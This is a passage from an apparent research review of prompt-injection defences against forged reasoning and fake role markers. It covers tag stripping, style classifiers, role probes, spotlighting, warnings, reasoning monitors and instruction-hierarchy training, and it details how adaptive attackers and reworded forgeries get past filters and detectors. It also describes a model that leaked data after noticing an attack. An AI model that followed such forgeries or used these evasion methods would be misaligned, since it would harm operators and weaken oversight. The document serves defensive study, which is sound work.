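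The agreeing-cues explanation predicts the near-perfect results in normal use and the near-total failure under attack. But these attacks imitated the user, not the model's reasoning. They also combined user-like content with imitation markers, so the success rates don't show which cue caused the failures.

### Models weigh the cues differently

To separate the cues, Edelman and colleagues gave models a finished conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one version, they pasted several real messages from different speakers into a single message, so the content suggested one role and the real markers another. In the other, every message contained random web text, which gave no clue to the speaker, and typed imitation markers suggested the wrong role.

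Fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 had the opposite tendency, and Qwen3.5-27B failed every time in both versions. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are better evidence that models differ than of how much any one model relies on a cue.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found similar differences without asking the models anything. They planted instructions in tool results and surrounded them with imitations of the model's turn markers. The characters were the same in every attempt, but they varied whether each marker reached the model as the real special token or as several ordinary ones. To rule out an effect of the extra tokens produced by splitting a marker, they added the same number of tokens elsewhere when they used the real one.

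On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with real markers and 40% with ordinary tokens. GLM-4.5 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B showed similar gaps. On Qwen3-8B, the rates were 83% and 75%, so the marker's text accounted for most of the attack's success. When Zhan and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B from reasoning before it acted, its gap grew from 8 to 50 percentage points. The model had apparently been using its reasoning to work out from the text that a new turn had begun. How much each cue matters can therefore vary within one model as well as between families.

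In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions. They kept the wording fixed and changed where each instruction appeared and which role it was assigned. Qwen 3 models mostly followed whichever message came later, while gpt-oss models mostly followed the developer message. Qwen 3.5 models were in between.

In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, the operator's policy prevailed less often in all 14 models when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was in a user message with a written label naming the operator. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. An outsider can write such a label, so the models share this weakness even though they otherwise follow different rules.

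A model can also recognise a marker without giving the marked text the authority it is meant to have. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight models settled conflicts between system and user instructions. Some favoured the system message, some were little affected by the role, and some followed the system less than they would have if both instructions had been in the same message. Llama-3.1-8B was the most extreme of this last group and followed the system in only 10% of conflicts, although real markers had a large effect on it in Zhan and colleagues' test.

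The models also differ internally. According to *CounterSteer*, the activation pattern that makes gpt-oss-20b follow injected commands overlaps substantially with its pattern for the user role, but in Qwen3-30B the two patterns are separate.

This variation is easier to explain if training doesn't fix how much weight a model gives each cue than if every model inherits the same habit from similar web text. However, none of these experiments tested the reasoning role, where models could weigh the cues more uniformly.

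### Habits from pretraining

Pretraining is still a likely source of the starting weights in the two-cue calculation. Web text is full of dialogue, and a model that predicts it well has to track who is speaking, usually without tags. Early GPT-3 users relied on this when they typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts. charlescye suspects that models inherit much of their role behaviour from pretraining and that it is hard to override with later training.

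In a related guess, Wang and colleagues attribute the position shortcut they describe to pretraining, which makes models very good at marking the first tokens of a text but includes little text with chat markers. When they also trained the vectors that represent those markers, to make them more distinctive, resistance to attack changed by at most five percentage points.

Edelman and colleagues reproduced the main training stages in miniature to see how such habits could develop. Their two-layer model learned an artificial language in which some tokens were more common in user messages and others in tool messages. The correct reply depended on whether a message came from a user or a tool, so the model had to distinguish the two.

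In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no labels or boundaries, and the other 10% marked them with ordinary text. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to converse, then used real special markers and included no attacks. After this stage, the model handled normal conversations almost perfectly and fake markers alone did not fool it, but a tool message with user-like content did.

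In the last stage, half of the conversations contained messages with misleading content, paired with correct replies. The model learned to resist misleading content, but now fake markers alone fooled it, and attacks that combined the two still mostly worked. Its attention had moved from the content of the last message to the most recent role label, and it didn't distinguish a label after a real marker from one after a fake, because no stage of training had required it to. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against one kind of cue likewise gave it little protection against the other.

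The toy experiment supports the agreeing-cues and pretraining explanations together. The model began with a preference for content, instruction tuning left that preference in place, and only conflicting examples changed it. But the researchers tried only one pretraining mixture, so they can't say whether the preference came from the unlabelled text, which made up 90% of the mixture, or from content being easier to learn.

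In full-sized models, later training does change the balance between the influence of real markers and that of the text. Zhan and colleagues compared Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Seed-OSS-36B before and after instruction tuning. They measured how much a real marker, compared with the same characters as ordinary tokens, increased the model's preference for the attacker's tool over the user's. The effect was larger after tuning in all three models, which shows that pretraining does not fix role habits for good. But Qwen3-8B still relied mainly on the text after tuning, so the change can be far from complete.

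### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most available comparisons are between finished models from different companies, which differ in data, size, training and reasoning style at once. Zhan and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause by comparing models before and after instruction tuning, but that tuning also changes many things, and they tested turn markers rather than reasoning.

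A better experiment would start from one open model, change a single training stage and keep the others fixed. Researchers could test the similar-styles explanation by training two copies to reason about the same problems in very different styles, then trying forgeries in each style on both copies. If style matters, each forgery should work mainly on the copy it imitates. They could test the agreeing-cues explanation by training another copy on examples of reasoning-like text inside user messages and tool results, with replies that treat it as an outsider's text. That copy should also resist forgeries in styles that the examples didn't include. If it resists only the familiar styles, it has learned to recognise those styles rather than to check where the text came from.

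Testing the necessary-trust explanation requires a different change, such as rewarding one copy of the model for checking its earlier conclusions before acting on them. If trust is the cause, that copy should become less vulnerable to both forged and prefilled reasoning. A copy that had only learned to identify its reasoning by the tag would resist the forgeries but still accept the prefilled text. Every copy would also need to be tested on the plain requests and reworded forgeries, so that a general increase in refusals isn't mistaken for better recognition of roles.

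Pretraining is the stage that takes the most compute to vary, because researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text without chat transcripts or other models' reasoning. They could first run a smaller test on the toy model by labelling every conversation in its pretraining data, instead of 10%, and then repeating the same instruction tuning. If misleading content no longer fooled the model, its reliance on content would have come from pretraining.

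## Filtering and detecting forged reasoning

A filter tries to catch hostile text before the model acts on it. Nasr and colleagues note that developers like this approach because it requires no change to the model. But forged reasoning can be hard to filter. The umbrella notes read like someone working out whether a question is allowed, and they contain no typed tag, no command addressed to an AI system and nothing dangerous.

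Researchers have tested few filters on forged reasoning itself.

| Filter | What it inspects | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Tag stripping | Typed reasoning tags | Forged reasoning in messages and documents |
| Style classifier | Whether text reads like a model's reasoning | Forged notes in an agent's memory |
| Automatic rewording | Nothing, because it rewrites every input | Forged reasoning, but to study style and not as a defence |
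| Injection classifier | Whether text resembles known attacks | Injected commands |
| Role-mismatch detector | Whether the model's activations fit the text's true role | Text that imitates the user |
| Reasoning monitor | The model's real reasoning as it appears | Attacks that derail or prolong reasoning |

### Removing typed tags

The simplest filter deletes typed reasoning tags from messages and documents. Illendula and colleagues measured how much this could help by sending the same text with and without tags. This experiment was separate from their comparison of reasoning voices.

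The researchers gave three open models a system message with 150 invented customer records from a financial company and rules against sharing them. The attacker controlled only the user's message, which contained a short forged thought followed by a request for the data. The models refused such requests without the forged thought. The researchers wrote 100 messages and sent each one to each model ten times with tags and ten times without, for 6,000 runs. They counted a leak if any complete value from a record, such as a phone number, appeared in the model's reasoning or its answer.

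| Model | Leaks with tags | Leaks without tags | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 3.8% | down 9.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5% | 9.8% | down 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 10.6% | 11.8% | up 1.2 |

Removing the tags prevented most leaks on GLM-5.3-Flash and some on Qwen3.8-27B, but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The benefit on GLM-5.3-Flash came mostly from one family of messages, whose success rate fell from 17.5% to 1.2%. These messages exploited the structure of a model's output, for instance by nesting one reasoning block inside another. Some of the other messages imitated session records or an administrator's approval, so the table covers more than forged reasoning.

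Without tags, a larger share of the remaining leaks appeared only in the reasoning, which users normally don't see. These made up 28.9% of leaks on GLM-5.3-Flash and 33.7% on Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 17.4% and 21.9% across both conditions. Illendula and colleagues conclude that stripping tags can move leaks into the reasoning. The counts support this only for Qwen3.8-27B, where reasoning-only leaks rose from 18 to 33. On GLM-5.3-Flash they fell from 19 to 11, and their share grew because other leaks fell faster.

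A company that checks only visible answers for private data would miss leaks in the model's reasoning. In some runs, the model's output identified the message as a likely attack, but the reasoning still contained the protected data.

Tag stripping takes little effort and is worth doing for models that respond to tags. In the Texas team's voice experiment, the most successful forgeries succeeded about four-fifths less often without tags. But the umbrella notes would pass through this filter unchanged because they have no tags.

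### Classifying text by its style

Illendula and colleagues recommend a classifier that flags text written like the deployed model's own reasoning, though they didn't build one. Ye and colleagues' forgeries mostly failed after full rewording, so a forgery reworded enough to pass the classifier might no longer fool the model.

The closest test involves agents with a memory, a store of notes that they keep between tasks. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes attacks that plant forged reasoning in this store, and a filter called SENTINEL that screens new notes. Its fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, examines notes that look like reasoning and measures five signs of forgery. One is whether a record of a decision came from an outside source. Another is whether the number of past runs that the note mentions fits the size of the memory. A third is how densely the note uses phrases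 from known forgeries. The filter combines the signs into a score:

F = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄ + *w*₅*s*₅

Each *s* is the strength of one sign, and each *w* is that sign's weight, with the weights adding up to one. The filter rejects any note whose score exceeds a threshold.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* reports that the SENTINEL filter cut the success rate of the original forgeries from 100% to 0%. But rewording the forgeries defeated the filter without weakening the attack. The reworded forgeries succeeded about as often with the filter as without it. On GPT-4o, they succeeded 100% of the time with the filter and 98% without it.

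An attacker using CoT Forgery may have less room to change the wording, because the attack depends more on style. But some of Ye and colleagues' partial rewordings barely reduced its success, so an attacker could look for changes that affect the classifier more than the model.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* proposes a defence that checks what happened instead of how a note is written, and it stopped both the original and the reworded forgeries. This works for false claims about past events, but the umbrella notes invent a rule, so the equivalent check would be to look for that rule in the company's system message.

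A style classifier would also have to let through harmless deliberation, such as a food writer weighing butter against oil or a user pasting in another chatbot's reasoning for comment. Using the model itself as the classifier looks unpromising, because Napa and colleagues found that models rarely notice changes to their own chains of thought and struggle to identify what has changed.

### Rewording every input

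A filter could also reword every input, so that nothing reaches the model in the style of its own reasoning. In their destyling experiment, Ye and colleagues reworded forgeries to find out why forgeries work, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. This doesn't show how well such a filter would work, because they reworded only the forgeries, told the rewording model which style to remove, and didn't measure the effect on harmless text. No attacker tried to get round the rewording either.

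*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, includes a rewording defence whose prompt asks for "neutral, factual information only". This defence might remove the deliberation from the umbrella notes but still give the assistant the invented rule, that umbrella owners may ask about the weather, as a plain statement of fact. If forged reasoning gets its authority from its style, the assistant should usually ignore that statement, but nobody has shown this with a filter in place.

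Rewording doesn't reliably stop ordinary commands from working either. *GitInject* (2026) tested two attacks on a coding agent, with each planted in a project's configuration file and, separately, in the description of a proposed change. The researchers made ten paraphrases of each attack for each location. All 20 in the configuration file succeeded and all 20 in the description failed, as the originals had. The paraphrases were meant to preserve the attacker's goal, as a faithful rewording filter would.

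Some rewording filters don't preserve the meaning of the text they reword. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), GPT-4o received a recommended paraphrasing prompt but kept returning a sentence about its training cut-off date instead of the paraphrase. A more explicit prompt fixed this. But even a good paraphrase can damage text whose exact form matters, such as a quotation, an error message or code.

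*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a more selective filter called a firewall. A language model receives the user's task and a tool's output, removes any injection unrelated to the task, and returns the rest in the same format. This would keep the quantities in a recipe intact. However, the firewall assumes that the user is honest, so it wouldn't inspect forged notes in the user's message. In the cooking example, it might also leave the notes in a web page, because the user has asked about Saturday's weather and the notes support that request.

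### Comparing the true role with the perceived one

Role probes make a different kind of filter possible. The provider's software always has a record of each message's true role. If a web page arrives as tool output but a probe classifies part of it as user text, the software can flag the mismatch before the model acts. Ye and colleagues left open whether this would work.

Edelman and colleagues first tried a simpler method, quoting part of a message and asking the model whether the user had sent it. In 1,000 conversations with planted text, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B gave the wrong source every time, which exposed the attack. When the attacker added an instruction to attribute everything to a tool, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

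A probe doesn't depend on the model's output, and the researchers' probe detected all of the planted text with or without the extra sentence. They trained it on conversations made of random tokens, labelling each token as part of a tool message or not, so it couldn't learn the wording of particular attacks. The detector scores a message by its most suspicious token, so an attacker can't lower the score by adding harmless text.

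On a larger test set, the detector could catch over 99% of injections with no false positives. That set included only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. In the comparison with direct questioning, the detector flagged none of 1,000 clean conversations, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 0.4%.

These results are for text that imitates the user. The detector might also catch the umbrella notes on a web page, because its probe also reacted to imitations of the assistant's messages. It would probably miss them in a chat message, because the probe only distinguishes tool text from everything else and would correctly class the message as non-tool text whether or not it contained forged reasoning.

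Detecting the chat version of the attack would require a probe that separates the user's text from the model's reasoning. The mismatch on gpt-oss-20b is large enough to look promising, but Ye and colleagues could not separate reasoning as cleanly in some other models.

Gupta and Tembey found role probes much less effective. They used Systemness to distinguish 2,000 injection attempts from 1,000 harmless prompts on each of two models. They measured performance by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier, where guessing scores 0.5.

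| Attacks compared with the harmless prompts | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the model obeyed | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Attacks that the model did not obey | 0.631 | 0.757 |

The low scores on failed attacks matter less than low scores on successful ones would, because missing an attack that fails does little harm. They also fit the role-confusion account, since an attack should fail if the model doesn't give the text a privileged role. PIShield, a detector trained to recognise injections, showed the opposite pattern on the Qwen model, scoring 0.898 on failed attacks and 0.637 on successful ones. A detector can therefore score well mainly by catching attacks that the model would have resisted.

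But even 0.822 is low for a filter. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lets 99% of harmless prompts through would catch only about 15% of the successful attacks.

The two studies tested different things. Edelman and colleagues looked for tool text that the model treated as someone else's, while Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to a system message and put the outside text inside the user's turn. Probe training also mattered. Edelman and colleagues built probes by the original method and chose the best of more than 100 versions for each model, but these still did worse than their own probes.

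### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose the cooking company's assistant reads 10,000 web pages a day, and ten of them contain an attack. A detector catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless pages. One per cent of 9,990 is about 100, so the company gets 110 alarms a day and only ten are real. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (attack rate × detection rate) / (attack rate × detection rate + (1 − attack rate) × false-positive rate)

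Here the share of alarms that are real is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.1% before half of the alarms were real. At 0.4%, the upper limit for Edelman and colleagues' detector, there would be about 40 false alarms a day.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how the filter handles flagged pages. If it blocks them all, the assistant loses about 100 harmless pages a day. If it instead sends them to a slower check that takes a second per page, checking all 110 takes less than two minutes.

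Real false-positive rates can be far higher than 1%, and the usual tests may not reveal this. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect injected commands in AgentDojo. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other points in the same attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in position and length. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98.

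The researchers therefore tested the probes on closely matched harmless cases. They also trained new probes with two kinds of matched example: the same point in the conversation without the injection, and a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The table shows the median share flagged across six models, in applications the probes had seen during training.

| Test case | Should the probe flag it? | Usual training | With matched examples |
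|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without its special formatting | Yes | 98% | 96% |
| Same point in the conversation, no injection | No | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | No | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | No | 90% | 33% |

The usual probes had largely learned to recognise the situation in which attacks occurred. At their default threshold, they would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to a second check, while the improved probes would send 74,000. If each check took one second, this would take 88 hours with the usual probes and 21 hours with the improved ones.

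In unseen applications, however, the improved probes flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting at the default threshold, while the usual probes flagged 95%.

Kale and Vishwanath didn't test forged reasoning, but a detector for it could easily have the same problem. If its training data contained forgeries and ordinary web pages, it might learn to flag all deliberation, including the food writer's thoughts on butter and oil. To prevent this, the training data would need harmless deliberation of the same length and in the same places as the forgeries.

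### Attackers who revise their text

A real attacker can keep changing the text until it gets past a filter. Nasr and colleagues tested this on four published filters: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models trained to distinguish known attacks from harmless prompts. Google doesn't disclose how Model Armor works.

The automated attacker generated many versions of an injection, kept the most promising and had a language model vary them further. After each attempt, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% against PIGuard. Human testers also found hundreds of injections that worked.

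A company can keep its filter's scores secret, which would give some attackers less information. But many of the successful texts looked harmless, and one presented the attacker's request as a routine office procedure. The researchers argue that a filter can't catch such texts without also flagging many more legitimate ones. The umbrella notes pose a similar problem, because a filter that detects only common attacks wouldn't flag a rule about umbrellas.

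MELON, another defence in the study, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON raises an alarm, on the assumption that the tool output caused them. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know about the second run. Success rose to 95% when the attacker knew about it and could instruct the agent to behave differently while summarising.

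Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) later found the same weakness in jailbreak detectors. An attacker with full knowledge of the system optimised each prompt both to make the model comply and to avoid detection, which drove detection rates close to zero. The detectors also raised more false alarms on harmless prompts that looked malicious.

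Results for some current products are much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic also runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. However, these test results don't measure how much any filter contributed.

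They also don't guarantee resistance to other kinds of attack. In Edelman and colleagues' simplest tests, text imitating the user hijacked the same model almost every time, although those tests may not have included all the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Neither set of figures is specifically about forged reasoning.

### Monitoring the model's real reasoning

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads each step of a model's reasoning as it appears and stops the model at the first unsafe step. The monitor is an ordinary language model with a prompt that lists six kinds of error, such as misreading the task, contradicting an earlier step or repeating itself without making progress.

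The monitor let about 98% of valid reasoning continue. It reduced the success rate of attacks that steer a model to a wrong conclusion to below 0.5%, and it also cut short attacks that make a model reason endlessly. The researchers didn't test it against CoT Forgery, but their list of errors includes ignoring the task's constraints, so a monitor that could see the company's system message might stop the cooking assistant when its reasoning repeated the umbrella rule.

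This approach avoids one source of false alarms, because deliberation on a web page matters only if it affects the model's reasoning. But interrupting 2% of valid reasoning would stop about 200 of every 10,000 harmless tasks. The monitor also needs the model's full chain of thought, which many companies that build on closed models can't see. And because the monitor is also a language model, it might accept the umbrella rule when the rule appears in the assistant's reasoning.

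## Warnings and markings placed in the prompt

A company that can't filter out every forgery can still tell its model how to treat outside text. The cooking company could warn the model in the system message that user messages and web pages may contain fake reasoning. It could also mark outside text, for instance by having its software put a symbol between the words of a web page and explaining the symbol in the system message. Neither defence requires retraining, but both depend on the model using the warning or marking.

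### A warning about fake reasoning

Cui, who wrote the role-confusion paper with Ye and Hadfield-Menell, later reported a quick test of such a warning. The team added a system message telling models to look out for manipulative user messages, "particularly in the form of spoofed reasoning", and ran CoT Forgery again. The requests came from *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a set limited to unambiguously harmful questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that attacks succeed less often on this set than on StrongREJECT.

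| Model | Success without the warning | Success with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 83% |

Cui calls the effect negligible. The *ClearHarm* dataset page on Hugging Face lists 179 requests, so a drop of five percentage points is about nine requests if the team used them all. Some of that drop could be due to chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

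The test could also have missed a small benefit from a warning. The forgeries worked so well on these models that a warning could have weakened their effect without changing many answers. Weaker forgeries, such as the partly reworded ones from the style experiments, would show a small benefit more clearly.

### The agent that repeated its user's warning

An agent in Ye and colleagues' web-page experiment failed in a similar way. Its user warned it not to execute malicious commands in the page's code, and the agent repeated the warning in its reasoning and planned to fetch the page only as text. It objected to the upload but then accepted the forged exception.

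The agent's objection may have come from the forged reasoning rather than from any check the agent made on it. In a sample injection from the same experiment, the forged paragraph starts with an admission that such uploads are usually forbidden, followed by a made-up exception. A model that only continued this reasoning would raise the same objection and dismiss it in the same way.

The user's warning was also about commands, while the forged paragraph is a conclusion that a command is allowed. The experiment had no unwarned agents for comparison, so the warning may still have prevented some failures.

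### Failing to notice or failing to obey

According to Cui, the models in the ClearHarm test often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still didn't identify the forgery. Cui concludes that they failed to perceive the forgery, rather than failing to follow the instruction hierarchy. If a model had recognised the fake reasoning but ignored the system message, it should have identified the fake and then complied anyway. A model that takes the fake reasoning for its own will look for a forgery in the user's message and find none.

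An experiment with ordinary injections supports this explanation. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, hid an instruction in text that five open models had to process, for instance by classifying its sentiment. In one condition, the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data. The table shows how often two of the models still followed the hidden instruction.

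| Form of the hidden instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| After an imitation of a new user turn, in ordinary tokens | 50.0% | 23.3% |
| After the same imitation, with real special tokens | 98.3% | 99.0% |

Every row used the same warning and the same hidden instruction. The warning worked well except when the instruction seemed to come from outside the text the warning covered. Forged reasoning could get past a warning in the same way, by not looking like part of the user's message.

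However, the same study weakens Cui's inference for gpt-oss-20b. The defensive sentence stopped nearly all attacks on Gemma-4-31B but none on gpt-oss-20b. The latter may be little affected by any defensive sentence, which would explain its unchanged 96% whether or not it mistook the forgery for its own reasoning.

A model might also see that the user wrote the notes and still believe them. The warning in Cui's test told models to look for fake reasoning but did not explain how to recognise it. The cooking assistant could take the umbrella notes as the user's honest account of a company rule, mention the warning, and find nothing suspicious. Like the persuasion account, this does not easily explain why reworded forgeries mostly fail even though they cite the same rules.

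Noticing an attack does not always prevent harm. In the customer-records experiment by Illendula and colleagues, models leaked information even after identifying a likely attack. Cui likewise notes that forged text can influence a model that has noticed it. Perception can therefore be one cause of failure among others.

A model's mention of a warning is also weak evidence about how it used the warning. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for a haiku about a quark, but researchers had altered the model's activations to plant the idea of antibiotics. When warned about the true topic, the model falsely reasoned that the user had corrected the request to antibiotics, and wrote about antibiotics. Changing activations is different from forging text, but a model could work a warning into a false justification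 for following a forged exception in much the same way.

Role probes could help show why a warning fails. If a forgery's CoTness stayed high despite the warning, that would be evidence that the model still perceived the forgery as its own reasoning. If CoTness fell but the model still complied, the failure would have another cause. Researchers could also tell the model exactly which sentences the user had written to look like reasoning. If the model still acted on them, failing to notice them could hardly be the only cause.

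charlescye reports that asking models to look for injections can help somewhat, but it is unclear whether they become better at perceiving roles or just spot text that looks suspicious. Even a successful warning would need follow-up to determine which.

The choice of models also limits Cui's result. All three came from OpenAI and learned to reason about rules through deliberative alignment, which may make an invented rule unusually hard for them to resist. The results from Gemma and gpt-oss-20b show that the effect of one sentence can vary greatly between developers, so a warning might work much better on another company's model. In preliminary tests by Illendula and colleagues, more text in the context seemed to weaken the defences in the system message, so longer inputs could make a warning less effective.

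### Spotlighting

When a warning comes at the start of a long input, the model has to infer which later text it applies to. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) proposed marking the text itself to show its source. They described three versions, each with a system message that explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

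To test them, the researchers generated 1,000 documents containing an instruction to forget all earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. An attack succeeded only if the model returned the keyword and nothing else. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Defence | What happens to the outside text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | About 50–60% |
| Warning only | Nothing | Almost unchanged |
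| Delimiting | A symbol goes before and after the document | About half the original rate |
| Datamarking | A symbol replaces every space, as in "umbrella^owners^may^ask" | 3.1% in summaries, 8.0% in question answering |
| Encoding | A standard code such as base64 replaces the text, so "umbrella" becomes "dW1icmVsbGE=" | 0.0% in summaries, 1.8% in question answering |

Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding reduced them sharply because the model made mistakes when decoding the text, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended datamarking as a minimum and encoding only for the most capable models. They advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can type the closing symbol and continue outside the marked area.

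Choosing a new marker for each request makes it harder for an attacker to copy the marker. If a marker consists of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*^*k* chance of guessing it. With a set of 20 characters and a five-character marker, the chance is 1 in 3.2 million. Datamarking would leave an attack written without spaces unmarked, so Hines and colleagues suggest inserting the marks at random points between tokens instead.

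These early results came from testing a very simple attack on 2023 models. The researchers acknowledged that they didn't clearly understand why spotlighting helped.

### What later tests found

Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting on the AgentDojo benchmark. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time, and human testers produced 265 successful attacks. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, did no better against the search, and human testers produced 178 successful attacks against it.

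One attack text that succeeded against prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step required before the user's request could go ahead. A model could know that the text came from a tool and still follow it, because tools sometimes report real requirements, and marking a text's source doesn't show whether its contents are true.

*AgentShield* (2026) found that spotlighting's effect on ordinary attacks also varies between models. It lowered the attacks' success rate on only one of the four models tested, Llama 3.3. It made no difference on DeepSeek-V3 and raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini.

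But these studies tested delimiting, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against. *No More, No Less* (2026) also uses delimiting, with random twelve-character markers that an attacker can't realistically guess, and doesn't test datamarking or encoding. The poor results are therefore little evidence about methods that mark the whole text.

There is also a theoretical limit on what any marking can guarantee. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers markings that never turn two different texts into the same one, as useful markings must not. Let *f*(*x*) be the marked version of a text *x*. For any model *M*, there is another model *M′* that reacts to marked text exactly as *M* reacts to the original:

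*M′*(*f*(*x*)) = *M*(*x*)

If *M* obeys the umbrella notes, *M′* obeys them when a symbol is placed between every word. A model that never obeys marked text would be safe, but marking text doesn't by itself stop a model from obeying it. The defence therefore rests on an assumption about the model that needs testing, although real models may not behave like *M′*.

### Continuous marking against forged reasoning

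Ye and colleagues list spotlighting among defences that signal the source throughout the text, but didn't test it. There seems to be no published test of datamarking or encoding against forged reasoning. There are two reasons to think these two methods might help.

A role tag appears only at the edges of a message, while a datamark appears at every word. In gpt-oss-20b, CoTness rises as a forged passage continues, so repeatedly marking the text's source might counteract the effect of its style, but only if the model treats the mark as evidence about who wrote the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* found that some models rely more on content than on structure, and those models might largely ignore the mark.

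Marks could also help by damaging the style of the forged reasoning, even if the model ignored their meaning. Because gpt-oss-20b is sensitive to single phrases and even to spaces, datamarking could disrupt the cues it relies on without rewording the argument.

Google's experience with ordinary injections makes this plausible. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Tests that varied parts of the defence suggested it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack text. If so, its success is weak evidence that the model had become better at recognising the source.

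Researchers could separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the explanation by running the same forgeries with both, with each alone, and with neither. If the marks alone worked as well as both together, the benefit would probably come from the marks disrupting the forgery's style. In that case, an attacker might find wording that still resembles reasoning after it is marked.

Spotlighting is harder to use against forged reasoning in a user's chat message. The system message normally instructs the model not to obey marked text, but an assistant has to follow its user's requests. The instruction would instead have to be that marked text may contain requests but is never the assistant's own reasoning, which is a finer distinction than the original experiments required the model to make.

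Reasoning models could also undo the marking when they restate text in their reasoning. The cooking assistant might read "umbrella^owners^may^ask" and write in its own reasoning that umbrella owners may ask about the weather. The rule would then appear without marks under a genuine reasoning tag. Encoding might make this more likely, because a model that decodes a page step by step could write out the entire forgery in its chain of thought. The models in the original spotlighting experiments had no separate reasoning stage, so their low attack rates don't rule this out.

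## Training models to resist forged or faulty reasoning

Warnings and markings work only if the model uses them. Training changes the model itself, so the cooking company would need no extra software or special wording. Researchers have trained models towards four goals, but have mostly tested them on attacks other than forged reasoning.

| What the model learns | Training signal | Closest test to forged reasoning |
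|---|---|---|
| To follow the higher-ranked role | Reward for obeying the system message when a lower-ranked message contradicts it | Fake system messages |
| To recover from bad reasoning | Reward for a good answer after a bad start to the reasoning | Prefilled reasoning and H-CoT |
| To decide on safety before reasoning | Refusal decisions copied from a safer model | Ordinary jailbreaks |
| To respond as if the attack text were absent | Internal activations matched with and without the attack | Prefilled reasoning |

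A model can resist prefilled reasoning without recognising that someone else wrote it, because it can treat the text as its own and still reach a different conclusion. Resistance to prefilled reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist forged reasoning in a user message or on a web page.

### Respecting roles

Wallace and colleagues introduced instruction-hierarchy training in 2024, but Wang and colleagues found that it can teach a model to refuse a familiar sentence regardless of its source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of training tasks that OpenAI designed to avoid such shortcuts.

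Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi", a blank for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks the answer. An attacker model fills the blank with a message meant to make the model being trained break the instruction, sees whether it worked, and revises it within a fixed number of tries. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model being trained for answers that pass the check. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict between instructions, so a failure usually means the model handled the conflict badly. On some tasks, the model is also penalised for needless refusals, for instance when it is asked for a password that the system message describes as not confidential.

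Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a set of acceptable answers that shrinks as each role adds its instructions. Let *B*₀ contain every possible answer, and let *C*ᵢ contain the answers that role *i* allows, starting with the highest-ranked role:

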